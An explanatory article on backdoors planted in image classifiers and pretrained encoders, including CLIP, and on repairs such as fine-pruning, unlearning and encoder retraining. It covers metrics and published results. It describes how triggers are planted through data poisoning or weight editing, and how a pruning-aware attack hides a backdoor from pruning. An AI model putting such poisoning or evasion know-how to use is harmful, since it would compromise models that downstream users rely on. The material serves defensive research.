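# Fine-pruning and unlearning for removing backdoors, from image classifiers to foundation models

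## Backdoors in image classifiers and in general-purpose encoders

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker (the trigger), the model produces an output that the attacker also chose. Early research on backdoors dealt with image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, and two ways of removing a backdoor come from that work. Fine-pruning removes the neurons that are inactive on ordinary inputs and then briefly retrains the network. Unlearning trains the network to stop responding to the trigger.

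Starting in 2021, researchers showed that encoders can also carry backdoors. An encoder turns an image or text into a list of numbers, and other people then build classifiers on those numbers, often many on one encoder. The encoder's output contains no labels, but the original versions of both repair methods rely on labels, so neither can be applied to encoders without changes.

### How a classifier works

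An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each class; the class with the highest probability is its answer. The computation runs through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron outputs one number, its activation. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, write the activations of layer $i$ as

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

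Here $a_{i-1}$ holds the activations of the previous layer ($a_0$ is the image itself), $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and biases that training adjusts, and $\phi$ is a fixed non-linear function. A common choice for $\phi$ is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. For example, it maps a weighted sum of 2.1 to 2.1 and one of −2.1 to 0. A neuron can therefore output exactly zero on many images, which is important for fine-pruning.

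Most of the image networks in this literature are convolutional. A convolutional layer passes small grids of weights, called filters, across the image or across the previous layer's output. Each filter produces a map, called a channel, of how strongly its pattern occurs at each position. All neurons in a channel share one filter, so pruning "a neuron" from a convolutional layer usually means removing a whole channel.

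Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on the training images are close to the true labels. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually done briefly and on a smaller dataset. People fine-tune a network to adapt it to a new task. A defender can also fine-tune it on clean data to try to remove a backdoor.

### A sticker on a stop sign

In the standard example, from *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained networks to find U.S. traffic signs and classify them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign. It was a yellow square for one network, a bomb for another and a flower for a third. The target class, which the attacker wants the network to assign to triggered inputs, was "speed limit".

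The three networks labelled 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. On signs without a sticker, their average accuracy was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a clean network. A buyer who checked only average accuracy on ordinary signs would have had little reason to reject any of them. Checking each class might have raised questions about the bomb network, which had 76.3% accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs, against 88.3% for the clean network. The team also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Although this was only one photograph, it shows that the trigger can work outside the dataset.

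Triggers can take forms other than stickers. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg reproduced a face-recognition backdoor triggered by a particular pair of sunglasses and a speech-recognition backdoor triggered by a noise pattern.

Gu and his co-authors then tested what happens when somebody reuses a backdoored network. They kept the convolutional layers of a backdoored network trained on U.S. traffic signs and retrained its last layers from scratch on clean images of Swedish signs, which fall into five classes instead of three. The resulting network was slightly more accurate on clean Swedish signs than one derived from a clean U.S. network (74.9% against 72.7%), but less accurate on Swedish signs with the sticker (61.6% against 70.2%). Part of the backdoor had therefore survived the change of task and classes, but it only lowered accuracy and no longer let the attacker choose the class assigned to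 a sign. Later attacks on encoders did let the attacker choose the class, even after the encoder was reused for a new task.

### Encoders, feature vectors and heads

The convolutional layers served as a reusable part in the Swedish experiment, and an encoder is designed to be one. It takes an input $x$ and outputs a feature vector $h(x)$, a list of numbers (often hundreds) that describes the input without assigning it to a class. To get labels, a user trains a small downstream classifier $f$, also called the head, on the feature vectors of her own labelled images. The full prediction is $f(h(x))$. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write in *Secure Transfer Learning* that training usually updates mainly the head and leaves the encoder frozen or nearly so.

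Encoders like these are one kind of foundation model, a large model pre-trained on broad data and reused by others for many tasks. In *Mudjacking*, Liu, Reiter and Gong (2024) compare such a model to an operating system. A provider runs the model as a cloud service, and clients send it inputs and build applications on the feature vectors it returns.

Pre-training needs no labels. Contrastive learning, the method behind most of the encoders discussed here, makes two altered versions of each image, such as two random crops, and trains the encoder to give those two similar feature vectors and different images dissimilar ones. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, applies the idea to pairs of image and text. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together to give an image and its caption similar vectors. CLIP can therefore be used as a zero-shot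 classifier, which has no trained head. The user encodes a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the class whose sentence vector is most similar to the image's.

"Similar" here nearly always means cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (same direction). Suppose an encoder outputs only two numbers, (3, 4) for a photo of a truck and (4, −3) for a photo of a dog. The dot product of these vectors is 3·4 + 4·(−3) = 0, so their similarity is 0. A second truck photo, with vector (6, 8), has similarity 50/(5·10) = 1 with the first, although its vector is twice as long.

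If a trigger is added to the dog photo, a backdoored encoder might output (4, 3). The similarity of this output to the truck's is 24/25 = 0.96, while its similarity to the output for the same dog photo without the trigger is 7/25 = 0.28. Any reasonable head that separates trucks from dogs will classify the triggered photo as a truck, even though nobody has tampered with the head.

In a classifier, the trigger leads directly to a label, whereas in an encoder it moves the image's feature vector towards those of a target class, and the wrong label appears only in a classifier later built on the encoder. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, point out that this makes the attacker's job harder in one respect. Someone poisoning labelled data can write the wrong label directly, but someone poisoning a contrastive encoder can only influence an image's feature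 vector and hope that the later classifier gives it the wanted label.

### When classifiers inherit the backdoor

The hope is often well founded. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) altered a clean encoder's weights so that triggered images got feature vectors close to that of a reference picture from the target class, while clean images kept roughly their original vectors. They then trained heads on the altered encoder in the normal way, with clean data.

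One test used a backdoored encoder pre-trained on the small images of CIFAR10, with a classifier head for STL10, another set of everyday objects in ten classes. When the team put a white square in the corner of every test image, the classifier labelled 99.73% of them "truck", the target class. This share is called the attack success rate. With a clean encoder it was 10.38%, which is about what one would expect if a tenth of the test images were trucks anyway. Accuracy on images without the square was 76.18% with the backdoored encoder and 76.14% with the clean one.

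One encoder can also carry several backdoors. Jia and his co-authors planted three, each with its own coloured square and aimed at its own downstream task. The success rates were 93.35% for traffic signs and 100% for both house-number digits and STL10. They also attacked CLIP's image encoder, and even zero-shot classifiers inherited the backdoor, with success rates from 99.82% to 100%. The 100% deserves little weight because it comes from the digits task, where, before the attack, zero-shot CLIP was right only 11.73% of the time and already put 53.55% of triggered images in the target class.

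A classifier built on a backdoored encoder does not always inherit the backdoor. The attack ties the trigger to a reference picture, so it works as intended only if the head labels that picture correctly. When the team tried three pictures of trucks one at a time, the attack succeeded in 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23% of cases, because the head misclassified the last two pictures. Using all three together brought the rate back to 99.24%. Carlini and Terzis found something similar with CLIP-type models: a zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable while a trained linear head on the same encoder was not, though they left the reason open. A low attack success rate with one head therefore doesn't show that the encoder is clean, because that particular head may not pass the backdoor on.

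Inspecting the finished classifier can also miss a backdoor. Jia and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on classifiers for three tasks. This detector tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class and flags a model whose anomaly score exceeds 2. The scores were 1.940, 1.340 and 1.251, so it flagged none of them. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) concludes from such results that defenders should scan the encoder itself.

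### How a backdoor gets in

The backdoor in the stop-sign networks came from training data in which stop signs with stickers were labelled "speed limit". BadEncoder instead alters the weights of an encoder that has already been trained. The attacker is either a dishonest provider or a third party who downloads a clean encoder, alters it and republishes it, so a user who gets the encoder directly from a trustworthy provider is safe from this attack.

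Poisoned pre-training data gets around that protection, because an honest provider can still collect the attacker's images. Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP-type models on 3 million captioned images from the web. Poisoning 300 of them (0.01%) gave the attack a success rate of about 50% against zero-shot classifiers, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy on clean images. The feature vectors of two unrelated images typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, which rose to 0.78 when both images carried the trigger.

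Adding clean data did little to weaken the attack. The same 300 poisoned images worked about equally well in a training set of 50,000 and in one of 3 million, while 75 began to lose their effect beyond a million. Larger models were also easier to backdoor than smaller ones, but the largest that was feasible to test had only roughly 30 million parameters, which is small by present standards.

*Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presented CorruptEncoder, which backdoors an encoder by poisoning a pre-training set of images without captions. The attack exploits the random cropping used in contrastive learning. When one crop of a poisoned image shows an object from the target class and the other shows the trigger, training pulls their feature vectors together. With 650 poisoned images, 0.5% of the pre-training set, the attack success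 rate was between 72.1% and 96.2% on four downstream tasks. Three earlier attacks reached between 1% and 76.7% in the same team's tests. Clean accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the unpoisoned encoder's. These main comparisons used a subset of ImageNet with only 100 classes for pre-training, which the team attributed to limited computing resources.

*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that, under such poisoning, the encoder learns both the trigger and the ordinary content of the poisoned images. The trigger links these images to one another and the content links them to the target class, so their feature vectors mix with those of the class's genuine members. The training loss on poisoned images also tends to fall at about the same rate as on clean ones. Both effects presumably weaken some defences for classifiers,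 which look for poisoned examples that form a separate cluster or that the network learns unusually fast.

Defenders also cannot rely on the trigger being a visible white square. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) lists later attacks on image encoders that hide the trigger in an image's frequency components or keep the distribution of feature vectors close to normal. Language encoders can also have backdoors, with words as triggers. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) reviews attacks on contrastive learning, including those on graph data and on federated learning, where many parties jointly train one model and an attacker can insert the backdoor through a model update.

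### What the defender has to work with

*Fine-Pruning* assumes the usual setting, in which the defender has the network's weights and a set of clean, labelled images that the attacker has never had access to. She can run the network, record its activations, and change or retrain any part of it. She does not know the trigger, the target class, or whether there is a backdoor at all.

Other papers assume the defender has more or less to work with. A provider who controls pre-training can try to keep the backdoor from forming. *CorruptEncoder* tests a change to the cropping step that takes both crops from nearly the same spot. This cut the attack success rate from 89.9% to 0.9%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images from 61.2% to 56.3%. The change doesn't help someone who receives a finished encoder. *Mudjacking* assumes a client has found one misclassified image and sends it to the provider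 with a correctly classified image of the same class. If the misclassified image carries a trigger, the provider has an example of it to work from, plus some clean images without labels.

*Secure Transfer Learning* considers the hardest setting for the defender. She downloaded the encoder from one source, collected the labelled data for the head from another, and trusts neither. An attacker may have put the same trigger in both, and then cleaning only one can leave the backdoor working. She has no separate set of images she knows are clean, and her hardware often cannot compute gradients for the whole encoder, which rules out retraining it end to end.

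## Choosing what to repair and how to measure removal

A defender could change two parts of a classifier built on an encoder, the head and the encoder itself. Which part needs changing depends on where the backdoor is, though the defender's position determines whether she can change it.

### Who can repair what

*Mudjacking*, by Liu and colleagues, assumes a cloud arrangement in which the provider holds the encoder's weights and the client holds the head. Only the provider can retrain the encoder, but it has no access to the heads that clients have built on it. Repair methods for classifiers usually compute an error from the predicted label, which the provider does not have. Even after a successful repair, the client may have to retrain her head because the repaired encoder gives somewhat different vectors for the same images.

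A client who has downloaded the encoder's weights can in principle change all of them. *PBP* (2024), a study of repairs for malware classifiers, describes the usual options. Linear probing trains the head and freezes the rest of the network, while ordinary fine-tuning updates all the weights. Two other options first reset the head to random weights, then either freeze it and train only the layers below or train the whole network.

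Resetting a backdoored classifier's last layer is a way to force its features to change. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) uses the last layer's weights as a proxy for the learned features, because the defender cannot observe the backdoor's own features without the trigger. The method pushes the new last layer's weights away from the old ones so that the features shift too. Even for ordinary classifiers, some repairs therefore aim to change the layers below the last one.

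Every option except linear probing needs gradients for the encoder, which the client in *Secure Transfer Learning* often cannot compute. Zhang and colleagues found that this limitation also makes it harder for the client to spot poisoned images in her own labelled data. Many detectors look for a separate cluster of poisoned images. That cluster was clear when the team trained the whole network on poisoned CIFAR10 images, but it blurred when they trained only a three-layer head on a frozen encoder. One detector, activation clustering, caught 71.92% of the images carrying a BadNets trigger, but a head trained on the remaining images still had an attack success rate of 76.02%, compared with 92.21% with no defence. The same detector caught no poisoned images when the trigger was blended faintly over the whole image.

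### Three measures

To test a repair, researchers plant a backdoor themselves, so they know the trigger $t$ and the target class $c$. They then measure three things on labelled test images, where $y$ is the true class of image $x$ and $x \oplus t$ is the image with the trigger added:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[\,f(h(x)) = y\,]$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr[\,f(h(x \oplus t)) = c \mid y \neq c\,]$$

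$$\text{triggered accuracy} = \Pr[\,f(h(x \oplus t)) = y \mid y \neq c\,]$$

$\Pr$ is the share of test images for which the statement holds. The condition $y \neq c$ leaves out images that already belong to the target class. If the target is "truck", a triggered truck labelled "truck" doesn't show whether the backdoor works. Papers differ on this, and Jia and colleagues, for instance, counted triggered trucks too.

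Names for the metrics also differ, especially for triggered accuracy. Liu and his co-authors abbreviate it to AccB. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a widely used software benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, calls it "robust accuracy", and *BDFirewall* (2025) calls it "poisoned sample accuracy".

All three measures need a classification head, because an encoder alone outputs no labels. Two of them also need the trigger, so a defender with a suspect model can measure clean accuracy directly but can only estimate the other two, using a recovered trigger.

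Attack success rate is misleading on its own, because a defence can lower it while ruining the model. Zhang and colleagues tried Anti-Backdoor Learning, which unlearns the training images whose loss falls fastest, on a traffic-sign classifier with a backdoored encoder and poisoned training data. At one setting, the attack success rate fell from 99.97% to 0.03%, but clean accuracy fell from 78.10% to 13.62%. Many studies therefore limit how much accuracy a defence may lose. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), for instance, stops pruning once clean accuracy has dropped by more than 5%.

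Clean accuracy doesn't measure how a model handles triggered images, and attack success rate counts only errors that fall in the target class. A repair may therefore lower the attack success rate just by moving triggered images from the target class to other wrong classes. Triggered accuracy, the share of triggered images assigned their true class, would not improve in that case.

### Repairing only the head

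In the default setup of the *Mudjacking* experiments, the attack is BadEncoder and the trigger is a white square in the bottom right corner of the image. The encoder is a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, pre-trained on CIFAR10 by contrastive learning. A two-layer head classifies STL10 images. Before repair, clean accuracy was 76.46%, the attack success rate was 99.82% and triggered accuracy was 0.10%.

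The team then assumed that a client had noticed one misclassified image with the trigger in it, and tried several ways of repairing her head while the encoder stayed frozen:

- Fine-tuning the head on that one image, with its correct label.
- Fine-tuning it on that image together with the client's clean training set.
- AI-Lancet, which compares the misclassified image with a correctly classified one, locates the neurons responsible for the error and adjusts them.
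- BEAGLE, which adds the trigger to clean training images, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes on the result.

BEAGLE normally recovers the trigger from several misclassified images. The client has only one, so the team gave BEAGLE either the trigger that the provider had recovered from the reported image or the exact trigger.

The last column of the table is the percentage of triggered images that remains after subtracting attack success and triggered accuracy from 100%.

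| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Triggered accuracy | Other wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.46% | 99.82% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Head, one image | 34.86% | 0.00% | 11.11% | 88.89% |
| Head, one image and training set | 76.54% | 0.44% | 11.14% | 88.42% |
| Head, AI-Lancet | 74.54% | 0.82% | 11.31% | 87.87% |
| Head, BEAGLE with recovered trigger | 76.34% | 5.22% | 54.33% | 40.45% |
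| Head, BEAGLE with exact trigger | 76.31% | 3.47% | 58.91% | 37.62% |
| Encoder, Mudjacking | 76.59% | 2.39% | 73.38% | 24.23% |

After fine-tuning the head on the reported image and the training set, nearly nine in ten triggered images still get a wrong label. By the first two measures, though, this looks like the best repair here. It has the lowest attack success rate of any method that preserved clean accuracy, and it beats the encoder repair.

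The 11% figure is suspicious. STL10 has ten equally large classes, and the measure leaves out the target class, so a head that put every triggered image into the same one of the other nine classes would be right for exactly one ninth of them, or 11.11%. The head trained on the single reported image has that score, and two other repairs come within 0.2 points of it. The most likely explanation is that these heads learned to send any image with a white square to a new class, presumably that of the reported image. The trigger would then still control the answer. Similarly, a car's classifier repaired this way might read a stop sign with a sticker on it as a warning sign instead of a speed limit, which is still wrong.

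All six repairs in the table also classified the reported image correctly, so the client could not have used that image to tell which ones had worked.

### Why the head cannot undo the damage

A head sees only feature vectors. If the trigger causes the encoder to give two images the same vector, no head can tell them apart:

$$h(x_1 \oplus t) = h(x_2 \oplus t) \;\Rightarrow\; f(h(x_1 \oplus t)) = f(h(x_2 \oplus t))$$

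Suppose the encoder maps a triggered dog photo and a triggered cat photo to the same vector, (4, 3). Whether a head labels that vector "dog" or "cat", it will be wrong about one of the photos, because the encoder has discarded the information in the pixels that distinguished the two animals.

Liu and his co-authors say head-only repair fails because the backdoor has already altered the vectors, and changing the head doesn't restore them. Their own BEAGLE result suggests that the loss was only partial. With the exact trigger, a retrained head classified 58.91% of triggered images correctly, which would be impossible if their vectors were all identical. The vectors must still have carried some information about the true class, and the head needed correctly labelled triggered examples to learn to use it. If the cat's vector had been (4, 3.1), a head could have learned to separate the two photos,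 though less reliably than if the vectors were far apart.

Repairing the encoder brought triggered accuracy to 73.38%, about three points below clean accuracy. *Mudjacking* does this by training the encoder to give an image nearly the same vector with and without the trigger. The comparison with head-only repair is not quite even, because the encoder repair used 50,000 clean unlabelled images while the client's training set has 5,000 labelled ones. It also covers only one encoder and task, and a larger head might have recovered somewhat more. Still, encoder repair beat the best head-only repair by more than 14 points, even though the head-only repair had the exact trigger, which a client would not normally have. Repairing the encoder also helps every client who uses it, not just the owner of one head.

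All this assumes that the client trained the head on clean data. If the attacker poisoned that data too, the client has to repair both parts.

### What a clean model would score

A model without a backdoor rarely has an attack success rate of zero, because some of its ordinary mistakes fall in the target class. The classifier on the repaired encoder mislabelled 23.41% of clean images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 2.6% of images from other classes would be labelled as the target class. The repaired encoder's attack success rate of 2.39% is therefore about as low as one could expect.

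With two classes the baseline is much higher, because every mistake on a triggered input from the other class counts as a success for the attacker. *Mudjacking* repaired language encoders and tested them on two such tasks, classifying the sentiment of film reviews and recognising hate speech. After repair, attack success rates were between 17.07% and 24.34%, which would be poor for an image classifier with ten classes. But the classifiers also got 17% to 20% of inputs without the trigger wrong. In three of the four cases the attack success rate was within one percentage point of this ordinary error rate, and in the fourth it was about four points higher. The paper concludes that the repaired encoders behave much like clean ones.

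The overall error rate is only a rough baseline, because error rates can differ between classes. For a sentiment classifier that is right 80% of the time but mislabels 30% of negative reviews and 10% of positive ones, the baseline is 30% if the attacker's target is "positive" and 10% if it is "negative". Triggered accuracy adds no information here, because with two classes it equals 100% minus the attack success rate.

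A trigger can also cause errors without any backdoor, by covering part of the picture. When the team used two squares in opposite corners, accuracy on triggered images after repair was 67.58%, about nine points below clean accuracy, and they suspect that the squares hid the object. Giving the same triggered inputs to a clean model provides a better baseline. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* does this and measures the backdoor's effect as the difference in attack success rate between the backdoored and clean models. The correction can be large. With zero-shot CLIP on house-number digits, the clean model already put more than half of the triggered images in the target class.

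### Measuring the cost against a never-poisoned model

Papers usually report how much a defence lowers the backdoored model's clean accuracy. That drop needs a baseline too, because a defence might lower the accuracy of any model, backdoored or not. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and recommended that researchers also report how a defence affects models without a backdoor.

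Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, proposed a procedure for this. For each backdoored model they train a twin with the same settings and random seed, but with the original images in place of the poisoned ones. They then apply the identical defence to both. If $Q$ is clean accuracy, $M$ the backdoored model, $M_0$ the twin and $D$ the defence, the two costs are

$$\text{reported cost} = Q(M) - Q(D(M)), \qquad \text{tare} = Q(M_0) - Q(D(M_0))$$

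The tare is named after the weight of an empty container, which a scale subtracts. The twins' training sets contained up to ten poisoned images because *BackdoorBench* does not accept a poisoning rate of zero. The team used a twin only if its attack success rate was below 5%.

The main test used CIFAR10 classifiers with BadNets triggers in 10% of the training images and was repeated with eleven seeds. Fine-pruning raised clean accuracy on the backdoored models by about 0.2 points, from roughly 91.6% to 91.9%, but lowered it by 1.05 points on their twins without the backdoor, from 93.7% to 92.7%. The backdoored models had started about two points lower, so the retraining at the end of fine-pruning could make up for the accuracy lost to pruning. Plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 1.01 points on the backdoored models and 0.13 on the twins. SAU, an unlearning defence, lowered it by 1.39 points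 on the backdoored models and 2.70 on the twins.

The starting point can determine whether a defence appears to reduce accuracy. Training normally ends with a reduced learning rate, which adds some accuracy. For three of the sixteen attacks in *BackdoorBench*, the configuration schedules the first reduction for the epoch at which training stops, so it never happens. One of them is WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the image. On models trained the same way as WaNet's but never poisoned, three defences based on fine-tuning raised accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. When Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points. The earlier gain came from training that the models had missed. The team read 48 defence papers in full and found two whose claims of no accuracy loss depended on such models.

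The loss of accuracy also depends on how much clean data the defender has. On models without a backdoor, fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points when she had all of it. Accuracy losses from two papers are hard to compare unless both state this amount.

Someone with a suspect model usually doesn't know whether it has a backdoor, so both costs concern her. If the probability of a backdoor is $p$, her expected cost is

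$$(1-p)\cdot\text{tare} + p\cdot\text{reported cost}$$

With the fine-pruning figures and a one-in-ten chance of a backdoor, the expected loss is 0.9·1.05 + 0.1·(−0.22), or about 0.92 points. Using only the published figure for backdoored models would give a gain of 0.22 points instead.

Part of the difference between the two accuracy losses may come from the backdoored models' lower starting accuracy. Xu and his co-authors' design cannot separate this from the effect of removing the backdoor, and they do not claim that the difference measures the accuracy lost to removal. Training an exact clean twin also requires knowing which images were poisoned. As a substitute, the team used a separately trained clean model with the same architecture and settings. For four defences with stable results, the estimates from this substitute were off by 0.12 to 0.68 points on average, which is too imprecise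 to detect a loss as small as the one fine-tuning causes in a clean model. Someone who downloads an encoder often won't know the settings needed to train such a substitute.

All the main evidence comes from small image classifiers, and the team describes its one check on language models as exploratory. But the same question arises for encoders. When Liu and his co-authors built a digit classifier on their default encoder, clean accuracy rose from 69.07% before the repair to 78.49% after it. The repair included up to 200 more passes over clean images. Giving a never-poisoned encoder the same training would show how much of the rise was related to the backdoor.

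## Fine-pruning an image classifier

Fine-pruning relies on the observation that a backdoor tends to use neurons that are almost idle on clean inputs. Gu and colleagues noticed that the stickers in their traffic-sign experiments activated such neurons. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in a face-recognition network and a speech-recognition network. They suggest that a large network has more neurons than its task requires, and that training on triggered inputs makes some of the spare ones respond to the trigger. If so, a defender can find the backdoor's neurons without knowing the trigger by looking among those that are almost idle on clean inputs.

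### The procedure

The defender works through five steps:

1. Run a set of clean, labelled images (the validation set) through the network and record the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the channel with the lowest average.
3. Measure accuracy on the validation set again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, moving up from the least active channel, until accuracy has fallen past a limit chosen in advance. Liu and colleagues used a drop of 4% when they tested pruning on its own.
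5. Fine-tune what remains of the network on clean data, with a smaller learning rate than in the original training.

The method prunes only the last convolutional layer because later layers encode features more sparsely, so removing a channel there has a larger effect on the network's behaviour. Steps 1 to 4 take little compute because they only require running the network. Step 5 requires gradients but is still much faster than training from scratch. Fine-tuning AlexNet, an image network that the team used for speech, took less than an hour, whereas training it from scratch can take more than six days.

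The table below illustrates steps 1 to 4 with invented numbers for a layer of four channels. Before pruning, clean accuracy is 95.0% and the attack success rate is 98%. The last two columns show both scores after removing each row's channel and all the channels above it.

| Channel | Average activation, clean images | Average activation, triggered images | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
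| A | 0.00 | 0.00 | 95.0% | 98% |
| B | 0.02 | 2.10 | 94.7% | 3% |
| C | 0.85 | 0.80 | 78.0% | 3% |
| D | 1.40 | 0.60 | not removed | not removed |

The defender sees only the clean activations and clean accuracy. Removing A leaves the accuracy unchanged, and removing B lowers it by 0.3 points. Removing C would lower it by 17 points, well past her limit, so she puts C back and fine-tunes the network without A and B. The attack success rate falls from 98% to 3%, though she doesn't see this.

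Channels A, B and C correspond to three phases of pruning that Liu and colleagues saw, roughly, in their real networks. The defender first prunes channels that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, and neither clean accuracy nor the attack success rate changes. The defender then prunes channels that only triggered inputs activate, so the attack success rate drops while clean accuracy holds. Finally, the defender reaches channels that the network needs for its ordinary task, and stops when clean accuracy falls.

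In experiments, the attack success rate fell sharply once the team had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's channels. A defender cannot tell when this drop will occur in her own network, so she has to prune as far as clean accuracy allows and hope that this removes the backdoor's channels before the useful ones.

### Why fine-tuning alone can leave the backdoor in place

Fine-tuning changes a weight only as far as the clean training images give it a reason to. Suppose that the layers after the pruned one amount to a single weighted sum, $s = \sum_j v_j a_j$, where $a_j$ is the activation of channel $j$ and $v_j$ its weight. For one training image, gradient descent changes each weight by

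$$\Delta v_j = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\,a_j$$

Here $L$ is the error on the image and $\eta$ is the learning rate. With the activations from the table, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\partial L/\partial s = 0.5$, the weight of channel D changes by 0.07 and the weight of channel B by 0.001. If B were exactly zero on every clean image, its weight wouldn't change. The weights leading into B wouldn't change either, because ReLU passes no gradient back where its output is zero. After fine-tuning, B would still be about 2.10 on a triggered image and would still push the output towards the target class.

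Pruning doesn't depend on gradients, so it can remove the neurons that clean images don't activate. Fine-tuning then repairs the small loss of accuracy from pruning and changes the neurons that clean images do activate.

### Faces, spoken digits and traffic signs

*Fine-Pruning* tests this on three networks. The face-recognition network learned to identify 1,283 people from 100 images each. The team superimposed the sunglasses trigger on images of 180 of these people and relabelled those images as one target person. The speech network learned ten spoken digits from 3,000 recordings, plus 300 recordings that contained the noise trigger and were labelled as the next digit, with "9" becoming "0".

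The third network recognizes U.S. traffic signs, as in *BadNets*. For each training image, the team added a copy with a Post-it note on the sign and a wrong label chosen at random. This attack has no target class, so any misclassification counts as a success.

| Network | No defence | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% |
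| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

The table gives attack success rates. Fine-pruning left clean accuracy at 97.8% for faces, lowered it from 99.0% to 98.8% for digits and raised it from 84.9% to 87.3% for signs. The figures for pruning alone come from networks pruned until clean accuracy had dropped by about 4%.

The digit and sign results support combining the two steps, but the face results don't, because either step was enough there. The face results also fit poorly with the argument that fine-tuning cannot reach idle neurons, since the sunglasses backdoor should then have survived fine-tuning. Its neurons may have had a low average activation but responded to a few clean faces, which would be enough to produce gradients. Liu and colleagues do not explain the exception.

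The 28.8% for traffic signs looks like a poor result, but it measures something different from the other two rows. For an attack without a target class, the paper defines success as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on triggered inputs}}{\text{accuracy on clean inputs}}$$

The fine-pruned network's clean accuracy of 87.3% and attack success rate of 28.8% imply that it correctly classified about 62% of signs with a Post-it. By the same calculation, the figure was under 1% before the repair and about 7% after fine-tuning alone. Fine-pruning therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy on triggered signs, though it was still about 25 points below clean accuracy. For faces and digits, the paper reports only whether the attacker got the intended label, so it is unclear how often the repaired networks recognised the right person or digit.

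### An attacker who expects pruning

An attacker who knows that the defender will prune idle neurons can keep the backdoor out of them. Liu and colleagues built such an attack, which they call pruning-aware. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its idle channels, and then trains the smaller network on poisoned data. If it can't learn both the ordinary task and the backdoor, she puts a channel back and tries again. Finally, she restores the missing channels, because the customer expects a network of the agreed size, and lowers their biases so that they stay idle on clean inputs.

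The restored channels act as decoys. In the four-channel illustration, the attacker would leave A and B idle and train C and D to handle both the ordinary task and the trigger. Pruning A and B would then affect neither.

The same neuron can serve both normal classification and the backdoor because a ReLU output has no upper limit. Channel C might reach 0.8 on an ordinary image and 5 on a triggered one, and later layers can respond to the difference. A backdoor could also work by suppressing neurons that clean images normally activate.

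Pruning alone failed against this attack. On the face network, the attack success rate fell only once clean accuracy was below 23%. On the speech network, reducing attack success to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with a 4% drop for the original attack. On traffic signs, the attack success rate stayed high at every level of pruning.

Fine-tuning is more useful against the pruning-aware attack because clean images activate the backdoor's neurons, so training on those images changes the neurons' weights. Fine-pruning reduced the attack's success rate to 0% on faces, 0% on digits and 36.6% on signs, compared with 0%, 52% and 41.9% for fine-tuning alone.

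For digits, attack success was 52% without pruning and 0% with it. If pruning removed only decoys, skipping it should have made little difference, so the result suggests that pruning does more than that.

To compare the defender's options, the paper defines her utility as clean accuracy minus attack success rate. The attacker's utility is the negative of this, so whatever one gains the other loses. For the speech network:

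| Defence | Original attack | Pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.990 − 0.435 = 0.555 | 0.988 − 0.520 = 0.468 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.988 − 0.020 = 0.968 | 0.986 − 0.000 = 0.986 |

Fine-pruning gives the defender higher utility against both attacks, so she should choose it whichever attack she expects. An attacker who anticipates this does best with the original attack, which limits the defender's utility to 0.968 instead of 0.986.

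Liu and colleagues also claim that the original attack is the best response to a defender who only fine-tunes. This holds for traffic signs, where the original attack leaves the defender with −0.064 and the pruning-aware attack leaves her with 0.453. It doesn't hold for their speech network, where the original attack leaves her with 0.555 and the pruning-aware attack with 0.468. On faces, fine-tuning and fine-pruning are nearly tied.

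The measure gives a point of attack success the same weight as a point of lost accuracy, and not every defender would agree with that. Someone who uses face recognition to unlock a door would probably accept a few more rejected employees to keep out an intruder wearing the sunglasses that trigger the backdoor. The table also covers only two attacks, and a real attacker can invent others.

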